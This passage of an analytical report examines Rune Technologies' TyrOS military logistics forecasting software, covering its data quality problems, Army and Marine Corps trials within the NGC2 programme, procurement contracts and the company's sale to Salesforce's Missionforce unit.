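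False figures can come from a tired soldier, a broken sensor or an enemy with access to the network. The first two are more common, but an enemy could do more harm by lowering one unit's reported stock and raising another's, which might send convoys to the wrong place. Simple checks catch some false figures, for example by flagging a tank that gains fuel without a delivery, but they are less good at catching a plausible lie. In *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* (Olsen, 2026), an Army colonel who works on requirements for command software expects the NGC2 data layer to filter and validate incoming information. Olsen also writes that early experiments improved planning only when the units' own data was timely and reliable.

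TyrOS can also conflict with the Army's systems of record, the databases the Army treats as authoritative. Olsen wants NGC2 to draw on GCSS-Army and the personnel system and send improved figures back. This would spare soldiers from entering everything twice, but it would also let a bad estimate spread into the official record, where another program might treat it as a count. Keeping estimates and counts visibly separate would limit the damage, though staff would then have to decide which to believe when they differ.

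### Learning war from exercises

A forecasting model needs examples, and most of the US Army's recent examples come from training. Platz and Smith count more than 15 rotations a year through the combat training centres, where the Army sends brigades for large exercises. Each exercise produces data on consumption, but the records are thrown away instead of being saved and shared, so the next unit to arrive starts its projections from scratch.

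A model trained on data from exercises could predict every training rotation accurately and still be badly wrong in the first week of a war, because its data would reflect peacetime conditions. An exercise has a known end date, usually takes place on familiar ground and involves no real attacks on drivers or fuel depots. Fuel use may carry over fairly well, since a tank burns fuel on a training range much as it does elsewhere. Ammunition use carries over less well, because troops in these exercises mostly fire blanks and lasers at one another and stop when the scenario ends.

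The Army's answer is to keep updating the forecast. The U.S. Army's *The Future of Sustainment* says NGC2 uses real-time combat data to work out future rates of ammunition use. That should help after several days of fighting, if the reports get through. But the seven-day average in the fuel illustration barely moved on the first day of the attack, and jamming, radio silence and exhausted staff make reports scarce during heavy fighting. Planners could widen the safety margins at the start of a campaign, though this would mean moving supplies that may turn out to be unnecessary. They could also test the model on records from a unit, climate or type of operation it has never seen, which would reveal more than testing it on another rotation at the same training centre.

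### When staff stop checking

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its advice without looking closely, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. If 19 recommendations in 20 are sound, an officer with other work to do must examine about 20 to find each error. Saga's speed adds to the problem, because checking a plan properly may mean repeating part of the work that the software was supposed to save. If staff check well, some of the plans promised in "seconds" will still take hours.

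Few people in a brigade have the training to question the model. Platz and Smith write that Army units below division have no data analysts, engineers or programmers, and that their computers have little data analysis software beyond ordinary spreadsheets. Olsen says units need training and repetition to learn to interpret forecasts as well as view them. Olsen also considers logistics a lower-risk place to build trust in AI, because its decisions concern supply rather than lethal force. That is a fair argument for starting with logistics, although a battalion that runs out of fuel under attack may also lose people.

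A supply officer can catch many mistakes without understanding machine learning. In Olsen's example of an NGC2 alert, a commander learns that Bravo Company will need resupply in 18 hours at current rates of use and gets a recommended place to put the fuel. The officer can ask when the company last counted its fuel, whether it will be doing the same thing tomorrow and how wide the margin of error is. A call to the company may answer the first two questions if the link is working. Otherwise, the officer can take a minute to divide the last count by a planning figure from the manual on paper. If the result is far from the software's answer, that is a good reason to look again before sending the trucks.

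## Trials with Army and Marine Corps units

American soldiers and Marines used TyrOS in exercises in Hawaii and the Philippines in 2026, and Rune reports trials with several other Army units. No published figures show how accurate its forecasts were or how much staff time it saved. Most accounts of its use come from Rune or from Lockheed Martin, the defence contractor that led one of the teams Rune joined.

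### The first agreements

In September 2025, alongside the IQT investment, Rune Technologies announced agreements with the Marine Corps and the Army. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, which evaluates new equipment and methods, wanted to test decision-support software. Rune did not say how long this first phase would last or which Marines would use the software. Lieutenant Colonel Tim Smith of the laboratory called Rune's approach "purpose-built" for operations where an enemy disrupts communications, but he said this as the work began, before there were any results.

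The Army signed a cooperative research and development agreement with Rune. Under such agreements, the government can share staff, facilities and data with a company but cannot pay it. Rune would connect TyrOS to Army systems and work with other companies on common standards for supply data. These standards would help with the problem Platz and Smith described, of two brigades collecting fuel and water data differently. They would improve TyrOS's forecasts only by giving it cleaner data.

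### Rune's place in NGC2

Most of Rune's known Army trials are part of the NGC2 programme. The Army has had separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace, and NGC2 is meant to give them shared data. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) lists four layers of NGC2: transport (the radios and other links), infrastructure (including the computers), data, and applications. TyrOS is an application that draws its figures from the data layer.

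The Army paid for two competing prototypes. It gave Anduril $99.6 million over 11 months to equip the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*. It then hired Lockheed Martin to supply a data layer to the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2)*.

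Rune joined Lockheed's team in December 2025. It said the team's agreement was worth $30 million and promised to deploy TyrOS at every level of the division. In February 2026 it also joined Anduril's team, for six months of work to prepare TyrOS for use across the 4th Infantry Division. The $30 million for Lockheed's team and the $99.6 million for Anduril's cover all the companies involved, and Rune has not published its share of either.

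By May, Rune was describing TyrOS as the only application that both teams had chosen. That soon changed, because Lockheed's next reported exercise also used software from Striveworks, one of Anduril's original partners. The fact that two rival contractors chose TyrOS is modest evidence in its favour, though they could also have wanted a logistics product quickly and found few to choose from.

### Counting ammunition in Hawaii

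The most specific public account of TyrOS in use comes from Lightning Surge 2, a live-fire exercise in February 2026. Soldiers of the 25th Infantry Division fired M777 howitzers and HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. Lockheed Martin (2026) reported that the prototype recorded ammunition levels automatically as the weapons fired and linked them to TyrOS, so nobody had to count shells and radio the total to a supply officer.

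Lockheed said the link demonstrated "improved logistics and sustainment forecasting". It did not publish a forecast to compare with the rounds fired, or say how many weapons supplied data or for how long. The exercise is better evidence that the data connection worked than that forecasting improved. Even an automatic count can be wrong. For example, a system that subtracts each shot from an opening stock will miss rounds that one crew hands to another.

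This trial is more useful than one with blanks because the troops fire live ammunition. However, crews on a range usually know roughly how many rounds they will fire, so even an accurate forecast there would be weak evidence of how accurate forecasts would be in battle.

The division used TyrOS differently at Lightning Surge 4. Lockheed Martin's *Surging Ahead with Speed to Meet Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2)* (1 July 2026) describes using it to model fast-moving manoeuvres before field training. Lockheed says this lowers cost and risk but gives no figures for either. If the division later carried out the same manoeuvres, its supply staff could compare the fuel burned with the amount the model predicted, but Lockheed does not mention such a comparison.

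### Colorado and the Mojave Desert

The 4th Infantry Division had been testing Anduril's prototype since September 2025 in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting. The Army published some measures of NGC2 as a whole. For example, at Ivy Sting 3, which took place before Rune joined the team, the division met 11 of 13 critical objectives, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

The 4th Infantry Division spent more than two weeks in the field around the start of February 2026 for an exercise called Ivy Sting 4. The exercise covered logistics and ways to overcome jamming, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026). Rune Technologies said in February that it was already working with the division's supply staff, so the staff may have used TyrOS in the exercise. In the U.S. Army's *4th Infantry Division showcases Ivy Sting 4*, a squadron commander,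 Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott, said the technology let troops carry out their tasks "more efficiently and effectively", but his comment is not evidence about TyrOS because he was talking about several technologies together.

In May the division held a larger exercise, Ivy Mass, with an armoured brigade and a Stryker brigade in the simulated fight and another Stryker brigade in support. The same month, software companies and Army officials met at the division's base for Operation Jailbreak, where they tried to connect applications that did not yet work together. *Connecting Soldiers to Army Business Systems* (Dietz, 2026) compares the old and new ways of ordering a vehicle part. Previously, a soldier had to return to a command centre, log in to GCSS-Army or a similar system and enter the part's name, its number and a code for the unit's address. With a connected application, the soldier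 could check the stock and order the part from a device in the field.

Dietz does not name the applications or say how much time they saved. Reginald Shuford, an Army official who attended, noticed that some of the applications might overlap. The Army was working on rules to stop vendors from delivering the same thing twice.

Rune has at least one direct competitor within NGC2. Air, which was called Govini until June 2026 and was among Anduril's original partners, sells software that gives commanders advance warning about supply levels. *Air Books $200M DOW Contract for Army NGC2 Software Delivery* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Air ran field trials with the 4th Infantry Division and that troops used its software in the division's final test of the prototype. Any improvement in the division's supply work therefore could not be credited to Rune alone.

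That final test was Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert in late July. DefenseScoop reported that about 10,000 soldiers took part. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that there were about 8,900 participants, including parts of the brigade that supplies the division. DefenseScoop's reporter spent four days there and spoke with dozens of soldiers, vendors and officials. Soldiers liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications, but complained of overheating hardware, fairly frequent connection failures and applications that did not show all the data they needed. Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

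Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) also reports that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform. Others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. Ellis described NGC2 as "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

None of these three accounts of the exercise mentions Rune, although the company's six months with Anduril's team should have included July. The desert conditions are still relevant to TyrOS, because connections failed often enough to make offline software useful, but offline software also stops working when the computer overheats.

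### The security memo

Anduril's prototype had serious security problems in its first months. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a technology chief in the Army's information office, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance. The system also kept no log of what users did, so an enemy who got in might stay unnoticed (Reuters, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

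The Army had also not assessed the security of some outside companies' applications on the platform. Reviewers found 25 high-severity flaws in the code of one application. Three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed to be assessed for severity. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli as saying that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

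Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process of sorting and reducing security risks. Collins (2025) reports that the Army worked with the developer to fix the problems. These replies do not contradict Chiulli's description of the system as it stood on 5 September.

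Rune probably had no part in the prototype at the time of the memo. Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* lists Anduril's original partners as Govini, Instant Connect Enterprise, Microsoft, Palantir, Research Innovations and Striveworks. Five months after the memo, Rune announced that it had joined them. Rune had connected TyrOS to Palantir's software by July 2025, but there is no sign that this work was part of the prototype. Reuters did not name the flawed applications.

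Joe Welch, an Army official, told Axios that by the time of the desert exercise the Army was scanning every application's code and assessing its risks before admitting it. TyrOS should have gone through those checks. During recent testing, monitoring software noticed unusual behaviour in one application, which Axios does not identify, and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. Isolating an application protects the rest of the network, but if this happened to a logistics program during a battle, the supply staff would need another way to work.

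### From prototype to wider use

In June, the Army put Anduril in charge of NGC2's common data layer and left Lockheed to help install Anduril's product. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Anduril's follow-on contract begins with $162.8 million, about 9 percent of the maximum. Anduril will use that first sum to extend the data layer to I Corps, a headquarters that commands four divisions in the Pacific. The corps' units may be thousands of miles apart, so keeping them connected will be harder than it was within one training area.

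The Army announced its application contracts the following week. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) lists the nine companies, including Rune, that will share $93.6 million in the first year. That averages $10.4 million per company, but there is no reason to expect equal amounts, since the nine include General Dynamics Mission Systems, a large contractor. Air is also on the list, so the Army is still paying for both logistics products.

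After the desert exercise, officials had said they might drop redundant applications and poor hardware. Rune's selection in October suggests that the Army still wanted TyrOS after ten months of prototyping. It could have had several reasons. For example, a brigade might value a shared display of its stocks even if the forecasts were mediocre. The Army also plans to continue adding and removing vendors, so Rune will have to keep justifying its place.

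### Eighteen months with the 1st Cavalry Division

Rune's longest announced trial is outside NGC2, under its $2 million PORTAL award of March 2026. The award is from Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a US programme that funds research and development at small companies. SBIR projects normally start with a feasibility study (Phase I), but the Army let Rune go straight to development (Phase II).

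Rune Technologies said it would deploy TyrOS for 18 months at several levels of the 1st Cavalry Division in Texas, so the work should run until about September 2027. Staff Sergeant Mickey Reeve, PORTAL's programme manager, said Rune would develop the software using soldiers' feedback from demanding group training. Rune promised "measurable capabilities" and "clear technical milestones" but did not publish either. The award is about $110,000 a month, which would pay for a small team.

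The division is also likely to encounter NGC2 during the trial, because it belongs to III Armored Corps, which Lawrence says had begun to receive the system's basic layers by September 2026. If the division changes its networks and logistics software at the same time, it will be harder to tell which change caused any improvement.

When it announced the award, Rune said TyrOS had already shown its "resilience and efficacy" in exercises with the 25th and 4th Infantry Divisions, XVIII Airborne Corps and the 1st Cavalry Division. XVIII Airborne Corps commands the units the Army sends first in an emergency. Rune did not give the name, date or length of the exercise with that corps or of its earlier work with the 1st Cavalry Division. It also called the exercises "important milestones in developing measurable improvements", which suggests that most of the measuring was still to come.

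### Marines in the Philippines

The U.S. Marine Corps set up Project Dynamis, its own effort to modernise command and control, after a September 2025 memorandum from its second most senior officer. Marines and software engineers work together in short bursts of development, called serials. In May 2026, shortly after the seventh serial ended, Rune Technologies announced that it had joined the project as its only supplier of logistics command software.

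Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs Project Dynamis, said in Rune's announcement that the serial had shown TyrOS to be "a game-changer". Smith was better placed than any outsider to judge the software, but had an interest in the project's success and cited no results.

At Balikatan 26, a large exercise in the Philippines, a joint task force used TyrOS for logistics reporting. Commanders could see supplies of food, water and fuel, and personnel numbers. Rune says this supported "thousands of Marines, Soldiers, and Sailors", meaning the people whose supplies TyrOS tracked. Far fewer would have used the program themselves.

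This appears to be the largest use of TyrOS that Rune has described, but it concerned reporting, so it does not show how well the software predicts fuel needs. The islands of the Philippines are also a natural place to test software for poor networks, but Rune did not say whether units lost their connections during the exercise or, if they did, how well TyrOS reconciled their records.

### What a sound test would compare

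A sound test would have TyrOS and the supply staff forecast the same unit's needs in advance, then compare both forecasts with what the unit used. The staff would work with their usual spreadsheets and planning figures. Someone outside Rune and the Army's programme office should keep copies of both forecasts so that neither side can change them later.

The choice of measure can change the result. In this invented example, a battalion attacks on the third day.

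| Day | Fuel used, litres | Staff's forecast | Software's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 13,000 |
| 4 | 13,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |

The staff's forecasts are wrong by 3,750 litres a day on average and the software's by 2,500, a third less. On the day of the attack, however, the software's forecast is 7,000 litres too low and the staff's is 5,000 too low. A commander might reasonably prefer the staff's forecasts, because running out of fuel in an attack is much worse than having too much on a quiet day. The evaluators should report the days of heaviest fuel use separately and distinguish shortages from surpluses.

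Trials should also compare TyrOS with a simple program, such as one that averages the last three days. If TyrOS cannot beat that, its machine learning is adding little. Better counting could also improve results, even without better forecasts. To separate the two effects, some staff could make their usual forecasts from the automatic counts that TyrOS receives. If their forecasts are as good as the software's, the Army mostly needs sensors rather than forecasting software.

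Time savings need a similar comparison. Evaluators should measure the time from when staff receive a mission to when a commander approves a supply plan, including any time staff spend checking and correcting the software's work. They should also cut the network without warning, for several hours in one run and several days in another, to see how quickly the forecasts get worse and whether the records agree once the network is back.

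Forecast errors are fairly quick to measure because each battalion produces a new one every day. Showing that fewer units run out of supplies takes much longer. Suppose units run short before 10 percent of deliveries with the old method and 5 percent with TyrOS. Evaluators would need about 430 deliveries with each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. An exercise in which six battalions each receive one delivery a day for ten days provides only 60, so the test would take about 15 such exercises, and probably more because deliveries within one exercise face the same weather, roads and enemy.

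That is roughly a year of rotations at the Army's combat training centres, by Platz and Smith's count. The 1st Cavalry Division's trial of TyrOS will last longer, though the division will spend only part of it on large exercises. If its brigades started using the software a few months apart, those still waiting could serve as a comparison group.

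## The Army's contract for TyrOS

On 16 June 2026, more than a month before the desert exercise, the Army awarded Rune a firm-fixed-price IDIQ contract that lets it buy TyrOS in quantity. The contract has a ceiling of $99 million, and the Army expects work under it to end on 15 June 2031. The award appears in *Contracts for June 16, 2026* (2026), a daily list of large contracts from the Pentagon, which official papers now call the Department of War.

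Under a firm fixed price, Rune must deliver what a unit orders for the agreed sum and pay for any overrun itself. On the same day, the Army gave MDB Group, a Virginia firm that supplies analysts, a contract under which the government instead repays the company's costs and adds a set fee. Fixed prices suit existing software because the seller knows roughly what another copy will cost. They are riskier for Rune when an order includes services, such as connecting TyrOS to a unit's other systems, because that work can take longer than expected.

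### One bid

According to the Pentagon's list, the Army invited bids online and received one. The Army's own notice, which HigherGov reproduces, states that the contract was awarded through a competition on the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace. Both accounts can be true because of how that marketplace works.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office set up Tradewinds, an online catalogue of technology, mostly AI and data products. A company submits a video of up to five minutes explaining its product and the military problem it would solve. Government assessors score the video, and if it passes, they mark the product "awardable" and add it to the catalogue. A military buyer can then negotiate with that company alone, without holding another competition, because the Pentagon treats the open call for videos and the scoring as the competition.

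Companies therefore compete mainly for a place in the catalogue, and the Army may be talking to only one of them by the time it writes a contract. This contract was for TyrOS by name, which only Rune sells, so a single bid was likely. Two other awards on the same list suggest that a single bid doesn't mean only one company could do the work. The Army Corps of Engineers gave appraisal firms in Houston and Phoenix separate $25 million contracts for the same kind of work, with the same end date, and each is listed as having received one bid.

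The Army had no competing offer to compare with Rune's price, although Air sells a rival product. Buyers of ordinary commercial software can check what other customers pay, but TyrOS's known customers are all military. The Army could still have asked Rune for its costs or past prices. The Army has not published the price of a licence or explained how it decided that price was fair.

The Army received 115 bids in the competition that led to Rune's PORTAL award, according to HigherGov's *W5170126CA041* (2026). The bidders were proposing research, and the Army may have chosen more than one of them, so TyrOS did not necessarily beat 114 finished products.

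### The increase in October

A modification on 2 October 2026 raised the contract's ceiling to $349 million. EconoTimes gives no reason for the increase, and the Army does not appear to have explained it publicly. The increase is less well documented than the original award, and a month later Dina still gave the contract's value as $99 million.

Agencies normally raise a contract's ceiling because they expect to order more than it allows. Later in October, the Army named Rune as one of the nine vendors of NGC2 applications. If the Army planned to buy those applications from Rune through the enterprise contract, it would have needed a higher ceiling, but no published document links the increase to NGC2.

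The new figure is also similar to those on other Army software contracts from the same few weeks. Jamison (2026), in *Defense Unicorns Lands $350M Army Software Delivery Contract*, reported an IDIQ contract for open-source software delivery tools that runs to 23 September 2031. Edwards reported on 13 October that Air's five-year NGC2 contract could reach $200 million. Officials may be choosing large ceilings to avoid modifying the contracts later. If so, the extra $250 million is a poor guide to how much TyrOS they plan to buy.

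If an agency changes the work under a contract well beyond what the original bidders could have expected, it is supposed to hold a new competition, and a rival can protest if it does not. The Army could more easily defend buying more of the same software, even at three and a half times the original amount, than adding a new product.

### From ceiling to spending

If the Army spent up to the new ceiling, it would spend an average of $70 million a year over the contract, compared with $20 million under the old ceiling. The increase came three and a half months into the contract, so if the Army had ordered nothing before then, the average for the remaining time would be closer to $74 million a year.

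The contract guarantees Rune much less than the ceiling. Federal rules require an IDIQ contract to include a minimum purchase, which must be more than a token amount but is often a tiny fraction of the ceiling. The notices do not give Rune's minimum or any sum the Army committed on signing. According to the Department of War's list, funding will be "determined with each order". By contrast, the list shows that the Army immediately obligated $10 million for MDB Group's contract.

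No orders under the TyrOS contract are publicly known, but there may well have been some. The Army said in its June notice that it would post later orders only "on an exception basis". The federal contract database publishes defence orders after a 90-day delay, so in early December 2026 it would not yet have shown anything signed since early September. That period includes the last weeks before the government's financial year ends on 30 September, when agencies hurry to spend money that is about to expire.

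The PORTAL award is the best-documented sum the Army has committed directly to Rune. HigherGov lists its value as $1,999,032, all of it obligated, which is about 0.6 percent of the enterprise contract's ceiling.

Contract ceilings often exceed early commitments by this much. In September 2026, the Army and a Pentagon task force gave ten companies IDIQ contracts for counter-drone equipment, with a combined ceiling of $4.15 billion. *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that officials had obligated $50 million, which it called less than 1 percent of the ceiling but is actually 1.2 percent. The contracts were a day old, so the share will presumably rise. The increase will depend partly on Congress, which had not passed a budget for the year beginning on 1 October and had extended the previous year's spending levels only until mid-December.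 Units that want TyrOS depend on the same budget.

The table applies different shares to Rune's contract ceiling. The 1.2 percent comes from the counter-drone awards, and the 9 percent is the first period's share of Anduril's $1.8 billion NGC2 contract.

| Share of the $349 million ordered | Total by June 2031 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 percent | $4.2 million | $0.8 million |
| 9 percent | $31 million | $6 million |
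| 50 percent | $175 million | $35 million |
| 100 percent | $349 million | $70 million |

The first two rows use figures from contracts that had barely begun, so they are a better guide to the first orders than to five years of sales. The October increase will affect Rune's revenue only if the Army orders more than the old ceiling allowed, which was 28 percent of the new one.

A high ceiling can still help a company before any orders arrive. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the counter-drone task force, said large IDIQ contracts help companies raise capital because they have "a reasonable expectation" of further business. A prospective buyer might expect the same. The modification came 27 days before Salesforce announced the purchase, but the two companies had probably begun talking earlier. There is no evidence that either event influenced the other.

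### Why the Army uses enterprise contracts

An enterprise contract sets prices and terms once for a large organisation, so that each office does not have to negotiate its own. In March 2026, the Army signed one with Anduril to combine more than 120 separate procurement actions that the Pentagon had managed for the company's commercial products, according to the U.S. Army (2026). Each action had needed staff to write, check and administer it. The combined contract is worth up to $20 billion over ten years, if the Army uses an optional second five-year period.

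Some of the savings come from buying directly, since a contractor that resells Anduril's products to the Army can add its own charge. Anduril also offers discounts based on the Army's annual spending, and the agreed terms save both sides weeks of negotiation. Gabe Chiulli, who had called Anduril's NGC2 prototype "very high risk" six months earlier, supported the contract, saying the Army had to buy and deploy software "with speed and efficiency".

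Rune had far fewer government contracts to combine, so the Army cannot have saved much administrative work yet. The benefit is mainly in future purchases. A brigade that liked TyrOS in an exercise could order it without starting its own procurement, and so could the Marines, the Navy or the Air Force. Buying directly from Rune may also save money, because Rune entered NGC2 on Lockheed's and Anduril's teams, and a lead contractor can charge for handling a partner's work.

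Rune Technologies said the contract would cut the time needed to buy TyrOS "from months to days". The paperwork could plausibly move that quickly, since the terms already exist. A unit would still have to find the money, get security approval to run the software on its network and train its staff.

### Depending on one vendor

The contract makes TyrOS easier to buy than a competing product without one, and a busy unit may never compare the two. Rune advertises that customers can order without "a separate and new competitive contracting action". The Army has promised that Anduril's enterprise contract "will not substitute for competition on any future programs". If it applies the same policy to Rune, the two statements are compatible as long as further orders for an existing product do not count as a new programme. But brigades could adopt TyrOS one after another through small orders, and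 the Army might never declare a new programme and invite bids.

Training and stored data then make it harder to switch suppliers. Suppose a division pays $1 million a year for one product and a rival offers an equally good one for $800,000. If retraining staff, moving records and reconnecting other systems costs $1 million, the division needs five years of savings to recover that. The existing supplier can therefore charge 25 percent more than its rival and still keep a customer who plans five years ahead. Agreed prices give the Army some protection until June 2031. After that it would have to negotiate again, possibly with many more units relying on the software.

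The Army's best protection against dependence on one vendor is to keep other suppliers available. Brent Ingraham, its acquisition chief, said of the counter-drone awards that "we don't want to be locked into a single vendor". In logistics software, the Army has contracts with both Rune and Air. NGC2's common data layer should also help, because an application that reads shared data is easier to replace than one that holds the only copy. Units should still make sure they can export their consumption history from TyrOS. Otherwise, a rival's software would have to start forecasting again from the planning figures in the manual.

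The data layer also makes the Army dependent on Anduril. When Anduril announced its NGC2 contract, it argued that "No single company should control every element" of the Army's command systems, Lawrence reported. Even if the Army uses applications from several companies, it could still find the data layer beneath them very hard to replace.

### What a new owner changes

The sale to Salesforce should not interrupt the contract. Federal law bars a company from transferring a government contract to another company unless the government accepts the new contractor in a novation agreement, which all three parties sign. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchases, a sale of shares does not require a novation agreement if the same legal company keeps the contract, controls the assets and does the work. In that case, Rune would remain the Army's contractor, with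 Salesforce as its owner. The companies have not published the legal form of their deal, but buyers of startups commonly keep the acquired company in existence, partly to avoid transferring its contracts.

If Salesforce later closed Rune and moved TyrOS and its staff into Salesforce itself, it would need the government's agreement, which officials could refuse. The Army can also object to a new owner more simply, by no longer placing orders.

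Rune will, however, lose its status as a small business, which the June list marks with an asterisk. The Small Business Administration includes a company's parent when it measures size. The limit for software publishers, the category the Army used for this contract, is in the tens of millions of dollars of average annual revenue. Salesforce expects revenue of about $46 billion this year. Rune will have 30 days after the sale to certify its new status.

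Losing small-business status matters little for Rune's enterprise contract, because the Army did not reserve it for small businesses. Rune can still receive orders, but the Army will no longer be able to count new ones towards its target for spending with small firms.

The sale affects SBIR awards more, because only small businesses can win Phase I and Phase II awards, and a firm with more than 500 employees, including those of its parent, does not qualify. The sale should not end Rune's work under its PORTAL contract, a Phase II award that runs until 23 August 2027, because the government checks eligibility when it makes an award and has already committed all the contract's money.

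The sale poses a greater risk to Rune's work for the Air Force. AFWERX, the service's innovation arm, chose Rune for a Phase I award to apply TyrOS to Agile Combat Employment, the practice of dispersing aircraft among many smaller bases, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Rune Technologies Selected by U.S. Air Force to Advance AI-Enabled Logistics*. Rune could win the larger Phase II award that might follow only if the Air Force made it before the sale closed.

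Salesforce may still benefit from the programme through Phase III, which covers sales and further development that grow out of earlier SBIR work. Agencies pay for Phase III from their ordinary budgets, the size limits do not apply, and an agency can give the contract to the original firm or its successor without a new competition. If TyrOS incorporates the PORTAL research, the Army could keep buying it this way after the enterprise contract ends in 2031. Although the programme is for small firms, letting a buyer as large as Salesforce keep a startup's SBIR rights may help such firms attract investment, because investors back startups partly in the hope of a sale like this one.

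## Missionforce, the Salesforce business Rune will join

When the sale closes, Rune will become part of Missionforce, which Salesforce launched on 16 September 2025. Salesforce had already sold software to the Army, Navy and Air Force for years, so Missionforce began with existing customers. In Washington Technology's *Salesforce launches new business unit for national security customers* (2025), Missionforce's chief executive, Kendall Collins, described it as "a product portfolio" as well as a business unit, and said those customers would keep dealing with the same Salesforce staff. Collins joined Salesforce in 2023 and was Benioff's chief of staff, according to OODA Loop's *Salesforce launches ‘Missionforce,’ a national security-focused business unit*.

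Missionforce concentrates on personnel, logistics and decision-making. Personnel is closest to Salesforce's original business, because recruiters track candidates much as salespeople track possible customers. Logistics is further from that business. Salesforce's tools record equipment and pass requests between offices, while Rune's TyrOS plans logistics for units in combat.

Before the Pentagon lets cloud software handle its data, it approves the software for a particular impact level. Level 5, or IL5, is the highest for unclassified data and covers material such as sensitive personnel files. Classified data requires IL6 or above. Salesforce's *Missionforce National Security Unveils IL5-Authorized AI Agents and Apps* (2026) announced in August that the company's main AI agent platform, Agentforce 360, had reached IL5. The platform runs in a separate part of Amazon's cloud that only US personnel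 operate. DefenseScoop's *Salesforce previews plans to deliver newly authorized ‘AI agents’ across DOD* (2026) reports that Salesforce also has a top-secret version that is air-gapped (not connected to outside networks). Company officials indicated that, to get IL5 approval, they had to attest that Anthropic's models were disabled.

### The Army agreement

On 26 January 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced an IDIQ contract with the Army that has a ceiling of $5.6 billion. The Army and other parts of the Pentagon can place orders for five years, with an option for five more. The ceiling is 16 times Rune's, but over ten years it averages $560 million a year, about 1.2 percent of the revenue Salesforce expects this year.

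One known order is for $72 million, or 1.3 percent of the ceiling. Salesforce reported that it is a licence agreement with the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force. Keith Hardiman, the department's deputy chief information officer, said such contracts speed up buying but did not comment on how well the software works.

Salesforce has usually sold to the Pentagon through systems integrators, firms that assemble other companies' products for the government. Its executives told DefenseScoop that they now want the Pentagon to treat the company as a prime contractor, which deals directly with the customer and is responsible for the result.

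Army Human Resources Command, which manages soldiers' careers, was the first military customer for the IL5 agents. The agents answer common questions, summarise a person's earlier cases and find the relevant policy in approved Army sources. Salesforce had already supplied the command with a new call centre, which it says was ready four months early and cost over $1 million less than planned. It is now giving 3,000 of the command's staff a shared system for handling cases, with an AI assistant, and plans to let 9.2 million soldiers, veterans and relatives settle routine questions without talking to anyone. The Army's recruiting organisation, which has 28,000 personnel, is adopting Salesforce's customer records software and its messaging service, Slack.

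The published results from the command all come from Salesforce. Military Times (2026) reports that the command handles more than 1,500 cases a day and that Salesforce expects the agents to save about $6 million a year, or about $11 a case, which is plausible for a few minutes of clerical work. Salesforce's figure of more than 55 million conversations a month is hard to believe, because it would mean about six a month for each of the 9.2 million people and more than 1,000 for every case. The count may include single messages or automatic notices, but Salesforce has not explained it.

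Military Times also cites an early review of the commercial version by Ryan Von of Salesforce Ben, a trade publication. Von found that the agents did best with routine, keyword-based requests and struggled with harder ones, such as personal recommendations. That version dates from late 2025, and AI models have improved considerably since. The weakness would still matter to a soldier asking which posting to take next. Salesforce says it wants to leave such career decisions to human staff.

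### The Air Force's vehicle fleet

The 441st Vehicle Support Chain Operations Squadron has 85 people and manages vehicles worth $13.5 billion for the whole Air Force. Salesforce's *U.S. Air Force Leverages Missionforce to Modernize Sustainment and Operations* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 84,000 vehicles in nearly 389 places, although a subheading in the same release gives 100,000. The squadron needed a new system because its old one was being retired. Salesforce says the old system could fail for days at a time.

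The new software shows vehicle records from several Air Force databases on one screen and helps staff estimate when each vehicle will reach the end of its life. Staff at a base can request a vehicle, and fleet managers can arrange the move. When the vehicle arrives, the receiving base logs it and updates the record of its condition. Salesforce says the system has supported more than 51,000 requests. A separate application, MELRAT, finds vehicles eligible for urgent tasks, such as supporting the president. Salesforce says this used to take days and now takes minutes.

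Salesforce is the only source for these results. The number of requests shows that people use the system, but only the MELRAT claim compares the new method with the old. Salesforce also says the software is "significantly reducing vehicle downtime" but gives no figure. A more reliable database does not guarantee that more vehicles work, so the useful comparison would be the share of vehicles fit to drive before and after the change.

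In July, Salesforce had not yet released the tool for coordinating repairs in the field, and the automatic budget calculations were incomplete. AI agents played little part in the work. The squadron was exploring whether AI could check vehicle identification numbers, predict maintenance from sensor data and take over the manual entry of data into systems of record. The manual entry suggests that other databases still hold some of the official records.

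### New models from OpenAI and Nvidia

In September 2026, Salesforce announced that it would add AI models from OpenAI and Nvidia to Missionforce. *Salesforce expands Missionforce with purpose-built AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that government staff will be able to look up authorised data and start Missionforce tasks from ChatGPT. Nvidia's models are more relevant to units without a network, because agencies will be able to train them on their own data and run them on their own computers, including air-gapped ones.

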